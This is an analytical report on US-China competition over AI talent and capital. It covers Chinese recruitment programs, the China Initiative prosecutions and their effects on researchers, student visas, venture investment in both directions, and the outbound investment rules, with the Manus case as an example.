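The United States has kept most of the researchers it already had, but it may be attracting a smaller share of new ones. The Paulson Institute, which collected the NeurIPS sample that Sheehan and Zhuang used, repeated its study with papers from the 2022 conference:

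| Authors in the sample | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 29% | nearly half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

People moving back probably doesn't explain a change this large in three years, since so few of the 100 did so in six. More likely, researchers who would once have gone abroad for a doctorate are staying in China, and Chinese universities are producing more top papers. The 2022 study noted that more Chinese-origin researchers were staying but gave no exact share. As many people as before could still be arriving in America, since a smaller share of a much larger group can be the same number.

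Beijing has also made some travel harder. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might give away confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and concern a small elite. If the reports are right, Chinese officials also think that people take valuable know-how with them when they travel, and that some of it could now reach the United States.

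### How much of the return did the programs cause?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many recruits returned because of the programs, since some of those who were paid would have gone home anyway. A researcher could estimate the number by comparing people who narrowly won an award with people who narrowly missed one, and seeing how many in each group moved. Shi and colleagues instead studied how recruits performed after they moved.

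Their results still suggest who is most likely to respond to an offer. In a Times Higher Education interview quoted by Inside Higher Ed, Wang said the program appealed much more to capable researchers who lacked the money to work independently than to the very best, who could already build their own groups abroad. A grant of 1 to 3 million yuan may well have been decisive for those who lacked money. Wang saw this partly as a failure of research funding in America and Europe, where early-career scientists find it increasingly hard to get started.

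In 2026, by contrast, American companies compete hard for leading AI researchers, and a government grant is small next to what a founder can raise from investors. Sheehan and Zhuang say researchers leave because of visa trouble, suspicion of Chinese scientists, pandemic travel restrictions and the chance to do frontier work in China in their own language. They don't mention talent programs, but they also didn't ask the ten returnees for their reasons.

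The share of Chinese graduates who stay in the United States is another reason to doubt that the programs changed much at the top of the field. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and technology doctorates in 2002, 92 percent were still in the country five years later, before the Thousand Talents Plan could have had much effect. In the AI sample, 87 percent were still there after six years, despite more than a decade of recruiting and much worse relations between the two countries. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but the share should have fallen further if the programs were drawing away America's best AI researchers.

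Across the sciences as a whole, studies have found a sharp rise in departures of Chinese-origin researchers from the United States over roughly the past five years. The rise began about a decade after the Thousand Talents Plan, when jobs in China were improving and Chinese scientists in America had started to worry about the China Initiative. Those two changes fit the timing better than the Thousand Talents Plan does, though its successor, Qiming, may have helped persuade some researchers to leave.

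## What did the US crackdown on researchers with China ties achieve?

The crackdown sent some thieves to prison but turned up very little spying at universities, and it made scientists of Chinese origin warier of studying and working in the United States. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on AI research, so the evidence comes from science as a whole or from medicine.

The best-known part of the crackdown was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, also began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018. Since 2025, the debate has centered on student visas.

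### From spying to paperwork

On the day it announced the Initiative, the Justice Department unsealed charges against the chipmaker United Microelectronics and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, over technology stolen from the American firm Micron. United Microelectronics later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and agreed to pay a $60 million fine, according to *The China Initiative* (2020), the department's review of the program's second year.

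The department also wanted to stop "non-traditional collectors", its term for people such as researchers and students who gather technology for Beijing. It considered universities especially vulnerable because they are open. But that openness also made spying hard to prosecute, since research that a professor plans to publish is rarely a trade secret. Adam Hickey, a senior official, acknowledged in the review that the research of talent program recruits "may not always be protected as a trade secret". Prosecutors could still charge a professor with hiding a Chinese post from the agency that paid for the research. Most campus charges were eventually for this kind of concealment, or for tax or visa fraud.

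### How many cases held up?

There is no official total of China Initiative cases, because the Justice Department never defined what counted as one. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) gives figures that the department supplied. Law360's *'Overheated'* has a separate count of academics, and MIT Technology Review built a database of every case it could find.

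| Source | What it covers | Prosecutions | Outcome by late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department figures in the Los Angeles Times | People at academic institutions | 12 | 4 convictions |
| Justice Department figures in the Los Angeles Times | Economic espionage and trade-secret theft outside universities | 16 | 4 convictions or guilty pleas |
| Law360 | Academics | Nearly two dozen | More dismissals than convictions |
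| MIT Technology Review | All cases | 77 | Convictions for less than a third of defendants |

The two academic counts may differ because the department left out Chinese students and visitors charged with hiding PLA ties. The conviction rates are low partly because many cases were still pending. But seven prosecutions of researchers failed between July and September 2021, a lot for federal prosecutors, who rarely lose. The government presented no evidence of espionage or theft in any of the four academic cases that ended in conviction.

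Some of the convictions were for minor offenses. A jury acquitted the mathematician Mingqing Xiao of grant fraud but convicted him on tax charges, and he received a year's probation and a $600 fine, according to the National Association of Scholars (2022).

The Department of Justice's public case list made the department's record look better than it was. In June 2021 the list had 71 prosecutions. That November, officials removed at least 20 and added about four, according to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. Internal emails show that staff removed cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal, along with a turtle-trafficking case unrelated to China. The department told congressional auditors that the press releases on the failed cases were still on its website, with notes about the outcome. But a success rate calculated from the new list would have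 left out most of the failures.

### Guan Lei, Gang Chen and Charles Lieber

Among the well-known academic cases, Guan Lei's was the closest to both AI and the PLA. Guan was a computer science graduate student visiting the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from China's National University of Defense Technology, which the PLA runs. FBI agents watched him for days, searched his emails and ran DNA tests on a hard drive from a dumpster. They learned that he had a scholarship linked to the PLA and that his adviser in China had posed for photos in full military uniform.

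The agents couldn't establish that Guan had spied, so prosecutors charged him with visa fraud, lying to the authorities and destroying evidence. He spent more than eight months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 without explaining why. Wotao Yin, who ran the UCLA laboratory, had told the FBI that Guan used only public data and that his code was the most advanced there. "If anything people would steal Guan's code," Yin said. FBI analysts had also warned internally that a civilian post with the PLA was a poor indicator that someone was hiding military ties, and an even poorer indicator of technology transfer.

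The criminal case was weak, but a hawk could still reasonably object to the visit. A student from a military university can take tacit knowledge home even if all the data is public. Visa rules address that worry better than criminal law does, because the government can refuse a visa without proving a crime. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, and President Biden kept the ban.

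Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 for allegedly leaving ties to China off a Department of Energy grant application. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. More than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting him, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). Energy Department officials told prosecutors that Chen hadn't been required to list those ties, and prosecutors dropped all charges after 371 days.

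The China Initiative's most prominent conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a nanotechnology researcher who had chaired Harvard's chemistry department. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, an article attacking the decision to end the program, puts the case first among the successes. In December 2021 a jury found that Lieber had lied to federal investigators about the Thousand Talents Plan and hidden income from a university in Wuhan. Prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets. A judge sentenced him to two days he had already served, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, so the conviction did not keep his expertise out of China.

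### Why the department ended the Initiative

Matthew Olsen, who took over the department's National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the program and ended it on February 23, 2022. In the speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that China's government "stands apart" as a threat and that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he said that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also mentioned universities' complaints that the grant cases were scaring scientists.

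Olsen's division would now supervise the academic cases. It would consider whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether the case involved national or economic security. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges. Prosecutors kept pursuing theft, and they charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, two years after the Initiative ended.

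### The defenders' case

Some of the Initiative's cases were sound. Two hospital researchers received prison terms of 33 and 30 months for stealing trade secrets, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021). In November 2021 a jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice (2021), about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That share partly reflects where investigators looked, but it is too high to dismiss. But the department had always been able to prosecute theft without a special program.

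A stronger argument is that deterrence doesn't appear in court records, as when a professor turns down a secret contract with a Chinese university because of the Initiative. The department's best evidence is its claim that a large number of researchers with undeclared PLA ties fled the country in the summer of 2020, after FBI interviews and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. But the department didn't say what they had been working on, and some of them may have been as harmless as Guan apparently was.

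Defenders can also point out that many researchers did ignore the disclosure rules. By July 2021 the NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned money or activities in China. A university can't judge whether a second job creates a conflict if it doesn't know about the job. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the technology think tank ITIF, treats "technology transfer disguised as collaboration" as part of a wider Chinese espionage campaign. But when so many people break a rule, some probably didn't understand it. Clearer forms and a chance to correct them would deal with honest mistakes with much less harm than arrests.

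### Did it drive scientists away?

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), later published in *PNAS*, used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China. By 2018, the number of junior researchers returning each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021, it was five to six times that level in mathematics, the physical sciences, engineering and computer science. The increase began long before the Initiative and sped up after the Initiative started. These are counts of people, not rates, so some of the growth may reflect a larger number of Chinese scientists in America. Xie and colleagues say that those who returned were still a very small share of the total.

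One of them was Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent UCLA computer scientist who now heads an AI institute at Peking University. After Zhu announced his plans, an article that spread on Chinese social media thanked Trump and the Initiative for sending top scientists home. The article doesn't establish why Zhu left.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

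- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The survey did not use a random sample. The researchers ran it on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and they warn that the answers probably exaggerate the harm. It is also much easier to consider leaving than to leave. Of those who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent were afraid of legal liability for mistakes on forms, as one would expect after prosecutions over forms. Faculty in engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI, were especially likely to consider avoiding these grants. If they stopped applying, the government would learn less about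 their foreign ties, because many of the disclosure rules come with the grants.

### Did it make research worse?

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of the NIH investigations by measuring how the gap between two groups of American life scientists changed after 2018. One group was 35,140 scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and the other was 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The scientists with partners in China published about 2 percent fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and their papers received about 10 percent fewer citations.

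Since the NIH had investigated only a few hundred people, most of the decline must have come from scientists who were never investigated. In interviews, several said they had become less willing to start projects with partners in China. The pandemic is another possible cause, although the gap began to change in 2019, before the pandemic started. Part of the drop in citations could also come from scientists in China citing American work less. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Jia and colleagues found a similar decline when they accounted for journal rankings. The study covers medicine and biology, not AI.

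The Initiative may also have hurt Chinese research, as its supporters would presumably have wanted. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans went on to publish lower-quality papers, on average, with weaker co-authors. The most productive researchers were affected most. This is some of the best evidence that the crackdown harmed China, but it doesn't isolate the effect on AI or military research.

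### Did it keep students away?

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, looked at students and citations. They used 129,223 online CVs of people who began science and technology doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and inferred from names who was ethnically Chinese. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to choose an American university, relative to other students. The drop was larger among those from top universities. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

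Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students went somewhere other than the United States between 2016 and 2019. Most went to other English-speaking countries, and there was no sign that more were staying in China. That is a poor result for hawks, since America lost the students but China's future scientists still got a good education abroad.

The Initiative can't be the main cause of this decline, which began more than two years before the program did. Flynn and colleagues blame a general sense of hostility. They note that student visa refusals did not increase, and that Chinese applications and enrollments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the US became 8 to 11 percent less productive.

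Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, especially recent and leading work, but those who had relied on it saw little or no decline in output. Together with Aghion's results, this suggests that losing American co-authors hurt Chinese researchers more than reading fewer American papers did. However, the two studies measure different things, and Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019. Their sample covers 11 broad fields, including computing, but they don't report separate results for AI.

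The distrust has outlasted the Initiative. In a 2026 survey of 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28 percent unconditionally supported a proposed scientific collaboration when the partner was China, compared with 68 percent when it was Germany. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* reports that scientists showed a similar bias in all four fields tested, including robotics.

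### Student visas since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. But by August Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students, roughly twice the number then in the country. He called a ban "insulting" and said smaller American universities would benefit from the students, according to hronika.info's *Трамп настаивает на выдаче 600 тысяч виз китайским студентам* (2025).

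*Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) reported 40,034 student visas for Chinese nationals, down 34 percent from 61,075 in 2024. Visas for Indian students also fell sharply, so measures aimed at China can't be the whole explanation. Some Chinese students may also have decided not to apply.

In July 2026 the administration tightened the rules again by limiting student visas to four years (CNA, *US limits stays of students, journalists*, 2026). The limit is hardest on doctoral students, who often need five years or more. Officials said the changes would reduce visa fraud and improve national security, while legal experts condemned them (Quaggin, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, 2026). Beijing hinted at retaliation. The 2020 ban at least tries to separate someone like Guan from a chemist with no military ties,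 but a time limit on all foreign students does little to distinguish them.

### Attempts to revive the Initiative

In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar program, the "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate didn't pass it. Some lawyers think the administration has revived the China Initiative without the name. Robert Fisher, who defended Gang Chen, said at a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with China ties, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Fisher sees the people who need a defense lawyer, so his impression may not be typical, and outsiders can't easily count investigations that don't lead to charges.

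A formal revival looks less likely after the November 2026 elections. Democrats will control the House from January and must decide whether to keep its Select Committee on China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026). But the Justice Department can investigate researchers without a new law, and Olsen's limits on academic cases were department policy, which his successors can change.

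## Has venture money between the two countries sped up China's AI?

American venture money probably helped some Chinese AI companies grow faster, but nobody has shown by how much. There is even less evidence that Chinese investors brought technology back to China from the American start-ups they backed. The best-known statistics on investment in both directions count the full value of each funding round, including other investors' money, so they overstate the foreign investors' role.

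### Chinese money in American start-ups

Much of this debate started with *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study from the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, then called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. Brown and Singh reported that Chinese investors took part in about 16 percent of American venture deals in 2015, compared with an average of 6 percent from 2010 to 2015. AI was among the main targets, along with robotics, self-driving vehicles, virtual reality and gene editing. The Pentagon was also interested in many of these technologies, and Brown and Singh warned that China was gaining experience with them as fast as the United States was.

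Before investing in a start-up, a fund's analysts usually ask the founders how the product works and what is still going wrong. Afterwards the fund may get regular reports or a seat on the board, though a fund that owns a tenth of the company can't order the engineers to hand over their code. It also hears pitches from many companies that it never backs. After a few years, a fund could have a good idea of which approaches American start-ups are trying and which have failed.

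One of Brown and Singh's examples is Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up that made technology for searching inside apps. The Chinese company Alibaba was a large investor in Quixey and one of its most important customers. In their account, which relies on a newspaper report, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work and then used Quixey's shortage of cash to get favorable financing terms. That left Alibaba better placed to bid for the technology or the whole company. This looks more like ruthless bargaining than espionage, and it doesn't show that any technology reached China.

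Brown and Singh also point out that a start-up with a Chinese investor may become off-limits as a Pentagon supplier, so the US military could lose access to a useful product even if no technology leaks.

### Why the government couldn't review these deals

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks. It dates from 1975, when US officials worried that oil-rich countries would buy too many American assets. When Brown and Singh wrote, CFIUS could review a deal only if a foreign investor would gain control of the company. This excluded minority stakes, many joint ventures and many purchases of assets from bankrupt companies. CFIUS reviewed about 150 deals a year, and Congress gave it no dedicated budget.

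Export controls didn't fill the gap, because they mostly apply to specific products, and a young start-up may not have a product yet.

Congress closed much of the gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that this law strengthened CFIUS's powers over foreign investment in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can now review even a small stake in such a company, but generally only if the investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions.

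The Pentagon study directly influenced the law. It circulated inside the government from early 2017, a year before the public saw it, and Senator John Cornyn cited it as an inspiration for the bill.

### How well did the Pentagon study hold up?

The most detailed criticism came from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank on China's economy. MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018) accepted that Chinese investment had risen sharply, but found three problems with the conclusions Brown and Singh drew from it.

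Funding rounds with at least one Chinese investor were worth $1.17 billion in 2013 and $11.52 billion in 2015, when they made up 16 percent of all American venture funding by value. These totals include money from every investor in a round, so if a Chinese fund put $1 million into a $50 million round, the whole $50 million counted. Chinese investors themselves therefore probably contributed much less. The total fell to around $6.2 billion in 2016 and 2017, and Beijing's limits on money leaving the country helped keep it down.

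MacroPolo's second objection is that Brown and Singh inferred the transfer of technology without demonstrating it. Beijing wants American technology, and Chinese funds invest in American start-ups, but it doesn't follow that the funds work for Beijing. Brown and Singh cited official titles awarded to one fund, Sinovation Ventures, as evidence of government sponsorship, but according to MacroPolo, Chinese authorities give similar titles to water parks and temples. The funds that did have state backing were among the least active in Silicon Valley, and people there said these funds couldn't get into good deals.

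The third problem is that Brown and Singh mistook Hax for a Chinese venture firm. They reported that it had joined nearly half of all deals involving Chinese investors from 2014 to 2016. Europeans founded and ran Hax, and a global venture firm called SOSV financed it. Hax gave start-ups $100,000 each and brought them to Shenzhen for a few months to develop their hardware. The mistake greatly inflates any count of Chinese deals. It probably makes little difference to the 16 percent figure, which is based on the value of deals, because Hax's investments were tiny.

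The MacroPolo article discloses that its author had worked with Sinovation's founder, Kai-Fu Lee. The points about whole rounds and about Hax are easy to check and don't depend on the author's view of Sinovation. Brown and Singh also wrongly assumed that nearly all Chinese science graduates would take their skills home because they had no visas to stay, when most of those with doctorates stayed.

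None of this shows that Chinese stakes were harmless, since an investor who learns something useful in a board meeting leaves no record for researchers to find. Brown and Singh also acknowledged some of the gaps, writing that there were too few examples to say that China had a standard approach. FIRRMA is easier to defend than the study behind it, because the law's test is based on what an investor would get access to, while Brown and Singh mostly counted investors they considered Chinese.

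MacroPolo agreed that some new controls were probably needed, but worried that broad restrictions could cut American robotics and drone companies off from help with manufacturing in Shenzhen. Silicon Valley had plenty of cash, so a sought-after start-up usually took Chinese money for another reason, such as to get that help or a partnership with Alibaba. Entrepreneurs said that a week's work in Shenzhen was worth a month in the United States.

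### American money in Chinese AI companies

In 2018 Congress also considered rules for American investment in China, but it weakened or dropped them, partly because of pressure from business. So American funds could keep backing most Chinese AI companies for more than six years after FIRRMA.

Data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up deals, give the best picture of how much they did before the rules changed. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies, or 17 percent of all the recorded deals. These 401 deals brought in $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37 percent of the money that Chinese AI companies raised. The figures for the other two groups below are calculated from percentages:

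| Who took part | Deals | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| At least one American investor | 401 (17%) | $40.2 billion (37%) |
| Chinese investors only | about 1,750 (76%) | about $50 billion (45%) |
| Others | about 150 (7%) | about $20 billion (18%) |

The $40.2 billion has the same flaw as the Pentagon's 16 percent, because it includes the full amount of any round Americans joined, even if they supplied only a small part of it. Crunchbase generally doesn't record how much each investor put in, so the American share of the money could be anywhere from a few percent to 37 percent.

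Deals with an American investor also averaged about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the rest. Americans may have picked the most promising companies, which would have raised a lot anyway, or their presence may have attracted other investors. The totals fit both explanations. If the second is right, American funds mattered beyond the money they invested themselves.

In February 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on investments by five firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. The committee found that they had put at least $3 billion into Chinese companies that worked on AI or other critical technologies, or that had links to China's military or its surveillance of Xinjiang, according to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*. OODA Loop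 reported that more than $1.9 billion went to AI companies and another $1.2 billion to semiconductors. Some of the firms' memos apparently showed a preference for investments that fitted Beijing's surveillance and technology goals.

These figures are more useful than the Crunchbase total because they cover the firms' own investments. But the committee chose the five firms as case studies, so the firms don't represent American investors in general. OODA Loop's summary describes the companies as supporting China's military and surveillance "directly or indirectly", which could cover both a PLA supplier and a firm whose customer once sold something to the police.

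### Is it the cash or the advice?

China could probably have replaced most of the American venture money. Brown and Singh quote an estimate by White House science advisers that Beijing planned to spend $150 billion over ten years on its chip industry, including state-influenced private funds. The $1.2 billion that the Select Committee traced to semiconductors is less than 1 percent of that. Most deals in Chinese AI companies involved only Chinese investors. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work.

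The advice, contacts and reputation that come with American money are therefore the more plausible concern. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) argued that American investors bring deep expertise and strong networks that help Chinese start-ups grow and undercut American competitors. A partner at a leading Silicon Valley firm who has watched dozens of software companies expand can tell a founder in Beijing when to hire a sales team or which customers to pursue first, and may know an engineer willing to move.

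An American investor's reputation may help a Chinese company even if the investor gives no advice. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, Emily Weinstein, who helped compile the Crunchbase figures, described American backing as a stamp of approval that attracts more investment from China and abroad. This matters most for young companies, which have no finished product to be judged on, and about 91 percent of the American deals were at venture stages.

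The Select Committee likewise blamed "funding, knowledge transfer and other intangible benefits" for strengthening China's priority sectors, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024). This is a reasonable account of how venture capital works, and investors advertise these benefits to founders, but it doesn't show how much American backing helped. That would require comparing Chinese start-ups that received American backing with similar ones that didn't, which the published totals don't do.

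Some hawks think the money matters too. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can." He has a point about companies that couldn't find another backer, since an American fund may determine whether a start-up survives when Chinese investors are short of money. His argument is less persuasive for companies that investors are already competing to fund.

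### What do Americans get out of it?

American funds invest in China to make money, and when a Chinese AI company they back succeeds, part of the profit goes to their clients in the United States. The funds also learn about the market, because an American on the board of a Beijing start-up hears what Chinese customers want and how good the local engineers are, some of which is hard to learn from California. The start-up can gain tacit knowledge from its American board member in the same way.

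Business groups add that investors from other countries could take the Americans' place. The United States would then lose the returns and the information, while the Chinese start-up would still get its money. The US Treasury Department shared this concern and said it would work with allies on similar rules, so that foreign money and know-how didn't fill the gap. Money from Europe or the Gulf could replace American money fairly easily, but a well-known Silicon Valley firm's contacts would be harder to replace, so restrictions might still hurt the start-up.

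American companies haven't always been free to choose what they share in China, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing still has policies that require foreign firms to transfer technology to Chinese ones as a condition of operating there. This is more of a problem for a manufacturer in a joint venture than for a fund with a minority stake.

### The outbound rules

President Biden ordered the first general restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology companies in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It covers companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It bans the deals that Treasury considers most dangerous and requires investors to report others. Investors have to work out for themselves which category a deal falls into, because officials don't approve each deal the way CFIUS does.

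The US Treasury Department said it wanted to cover only investments likely to bring "both capital and intangible benefits", so its rule exempts publicly traded shares and small passive stakes in investment funds. Someone who buys a few Alibaba shares, for example, doesn't get to advise its management. But if Singleton is right that capital alone is dangerous, these exemptions are hard to justify.

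Congress put the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Select Committee was a driving force behind it, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. The act extends the rules to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and to countries such as Russia and Iran, where existing sanctions already rule out most investment. Treasury can fine violators and force them to sell what they bought. The act expires after seven years, according to HSF Kramer's *codifying the outbound investment security program* (2026).

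Treasury must issue the final regulations by March 13, 2027. It published a proposal on October 22, 2026, and is taking comments until December 7. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. (The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.) The ban wouldn't apply to past deals, and the current rule stays in force until the final one replaces it, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

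### One deal under the current rule

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to pay $5 million for 8 percent of a start-up in Hangzhou that makes an AI coding assistant. The fund's lawyers would have to go through these questions:

1. Is the investor American? Yes, because the fund is organized under US law. The rule also applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live.
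2. Is the company Chinese? Yes, because it has its headquarters in Hangzhou. If it moved to Singapore, it would still count as Chinese as long as Chinese citizens owned at least half of it.
3. Does the rule cover this kind of deal? Yes. Buying part of a private company counts, however small the part. The fund couldn't avoid the rule by making a loan that later converts into shares.
4. Does the company develop AI? Yes, if it designs a model or substantially modifies someone else's. A company that only adapted an existing model for its own office work generally wouldn't count.
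5. What is the AI for, and how much computing power did its training take? The answer decides whether the deal is banned, reportable or neither.

The limits for the last question are measured in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. The rule bans investment if training took more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to Pillsbury's *prohibited and notifiable transactions*. It also bans investment, however few operations training took, if the company intends the system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. Below those limits, the fund has to report the deal if training took more than 10^23 operations, or if the company intends the AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

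Say that the coding assistant took 3 × 10^24 operations. The fund can invest, but it has to notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Small changes to the example lead to different results:

| What the start-up develops | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A shopping assistant trained with 10^22 operations | No report needed | Banned |
| The coding assistant, 3 × 10^24 operations | Report within 30 days | Banned |
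| A larger coding assistant, 2 × 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Software for the PLA to find targets, any size | Banned | Banned |

The fund also can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. It counts as knowing a fact if it had reason to know it, and Treasury can consider what the fund asked the start-up, which written assurances it sought and whether it ignored evasive answers.

The training limits were a rough test, because a model's size is a poor guide to whether an army wants it. Rhodium Group says Treasury is dropping them because AI is changing too fast for a single number to identify the advanced models. A flat ban is simpler and harder to evade. But its definition of an AI system includes anything that runs on a model, from office software to industrial robots and self-driving cars, so it would block investment in many companies of no interest to the PLA. If AI is an enabling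 technology, banning investment in any company that develops it comes close to banning investment in Chinese technology companies in general.

### Manus, from Beijing to Meta and back

Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports on its own. Benchmark Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, invested in the start-up, and by May the US Treasury was examining the deal under the new rule on outbound investment.

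That summer Manus became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Rhodium Group says the move left Treasury struggling to justify its review. The October proposal would make such moves less useful, because it would also count a company as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management or if its main business activities are in China.

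Within eight months of its launch, Manus was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Meta bought it at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. American rules were unlikely to stop the purchase. The COINS Act exempts deals in which an American buyer acquires an entire company outside China, presumably because such deals bring technology under American ownership.

China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026, and on April 27 the country's top economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). The stated reason was national security. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders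 were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus said it would operate independently again.

On October 8, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined, according to *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Reports of the round don't name Benchmark as an investor. Manus now plans to hire in China as well as abroad.

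Manus is only one company, but its history doesn't fit the hawkish argument well. After taking American money early, the company moved most of its work out of China and sold itself to an American buyer. Beijing evidently thought China was the country about to lose valuable technology. The October round also shows how easily a successful Chinese AI company can replace American money. A hawk could answer that Manus had already benefited from Benchmark's backing by then, and that Beijing's intervention shows why Americans shouldn't build up companies the Chinese state can take back.

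Investment know-how can also stay in China after an American firm leaves. HSG, one of the new round's investors, was the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, one of the five firms that the Select Committee investigated. The two separated after Sequoia announced a split in 2023, which ended HSG's formal tie with Silicon Valley, but HSG's partners kept what they had learned.

### How much American money still reaches Chinese AI?

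Nobody seems to have published a dollar figure for 2026. The best available sign is the number of notifications reported in the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the October proposal. In the rule's first 21 months, Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

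That is about 57 a year, the same as the yearly average of American deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the notifications include chip companies and several investors may report the same deal. They also leave out banned deals and AI companies too small or harmless to report. Still, American investors hadn't stopped backing Chinese technology companies by October 2026, though the notifications don't show whether they were investing millions or billions.

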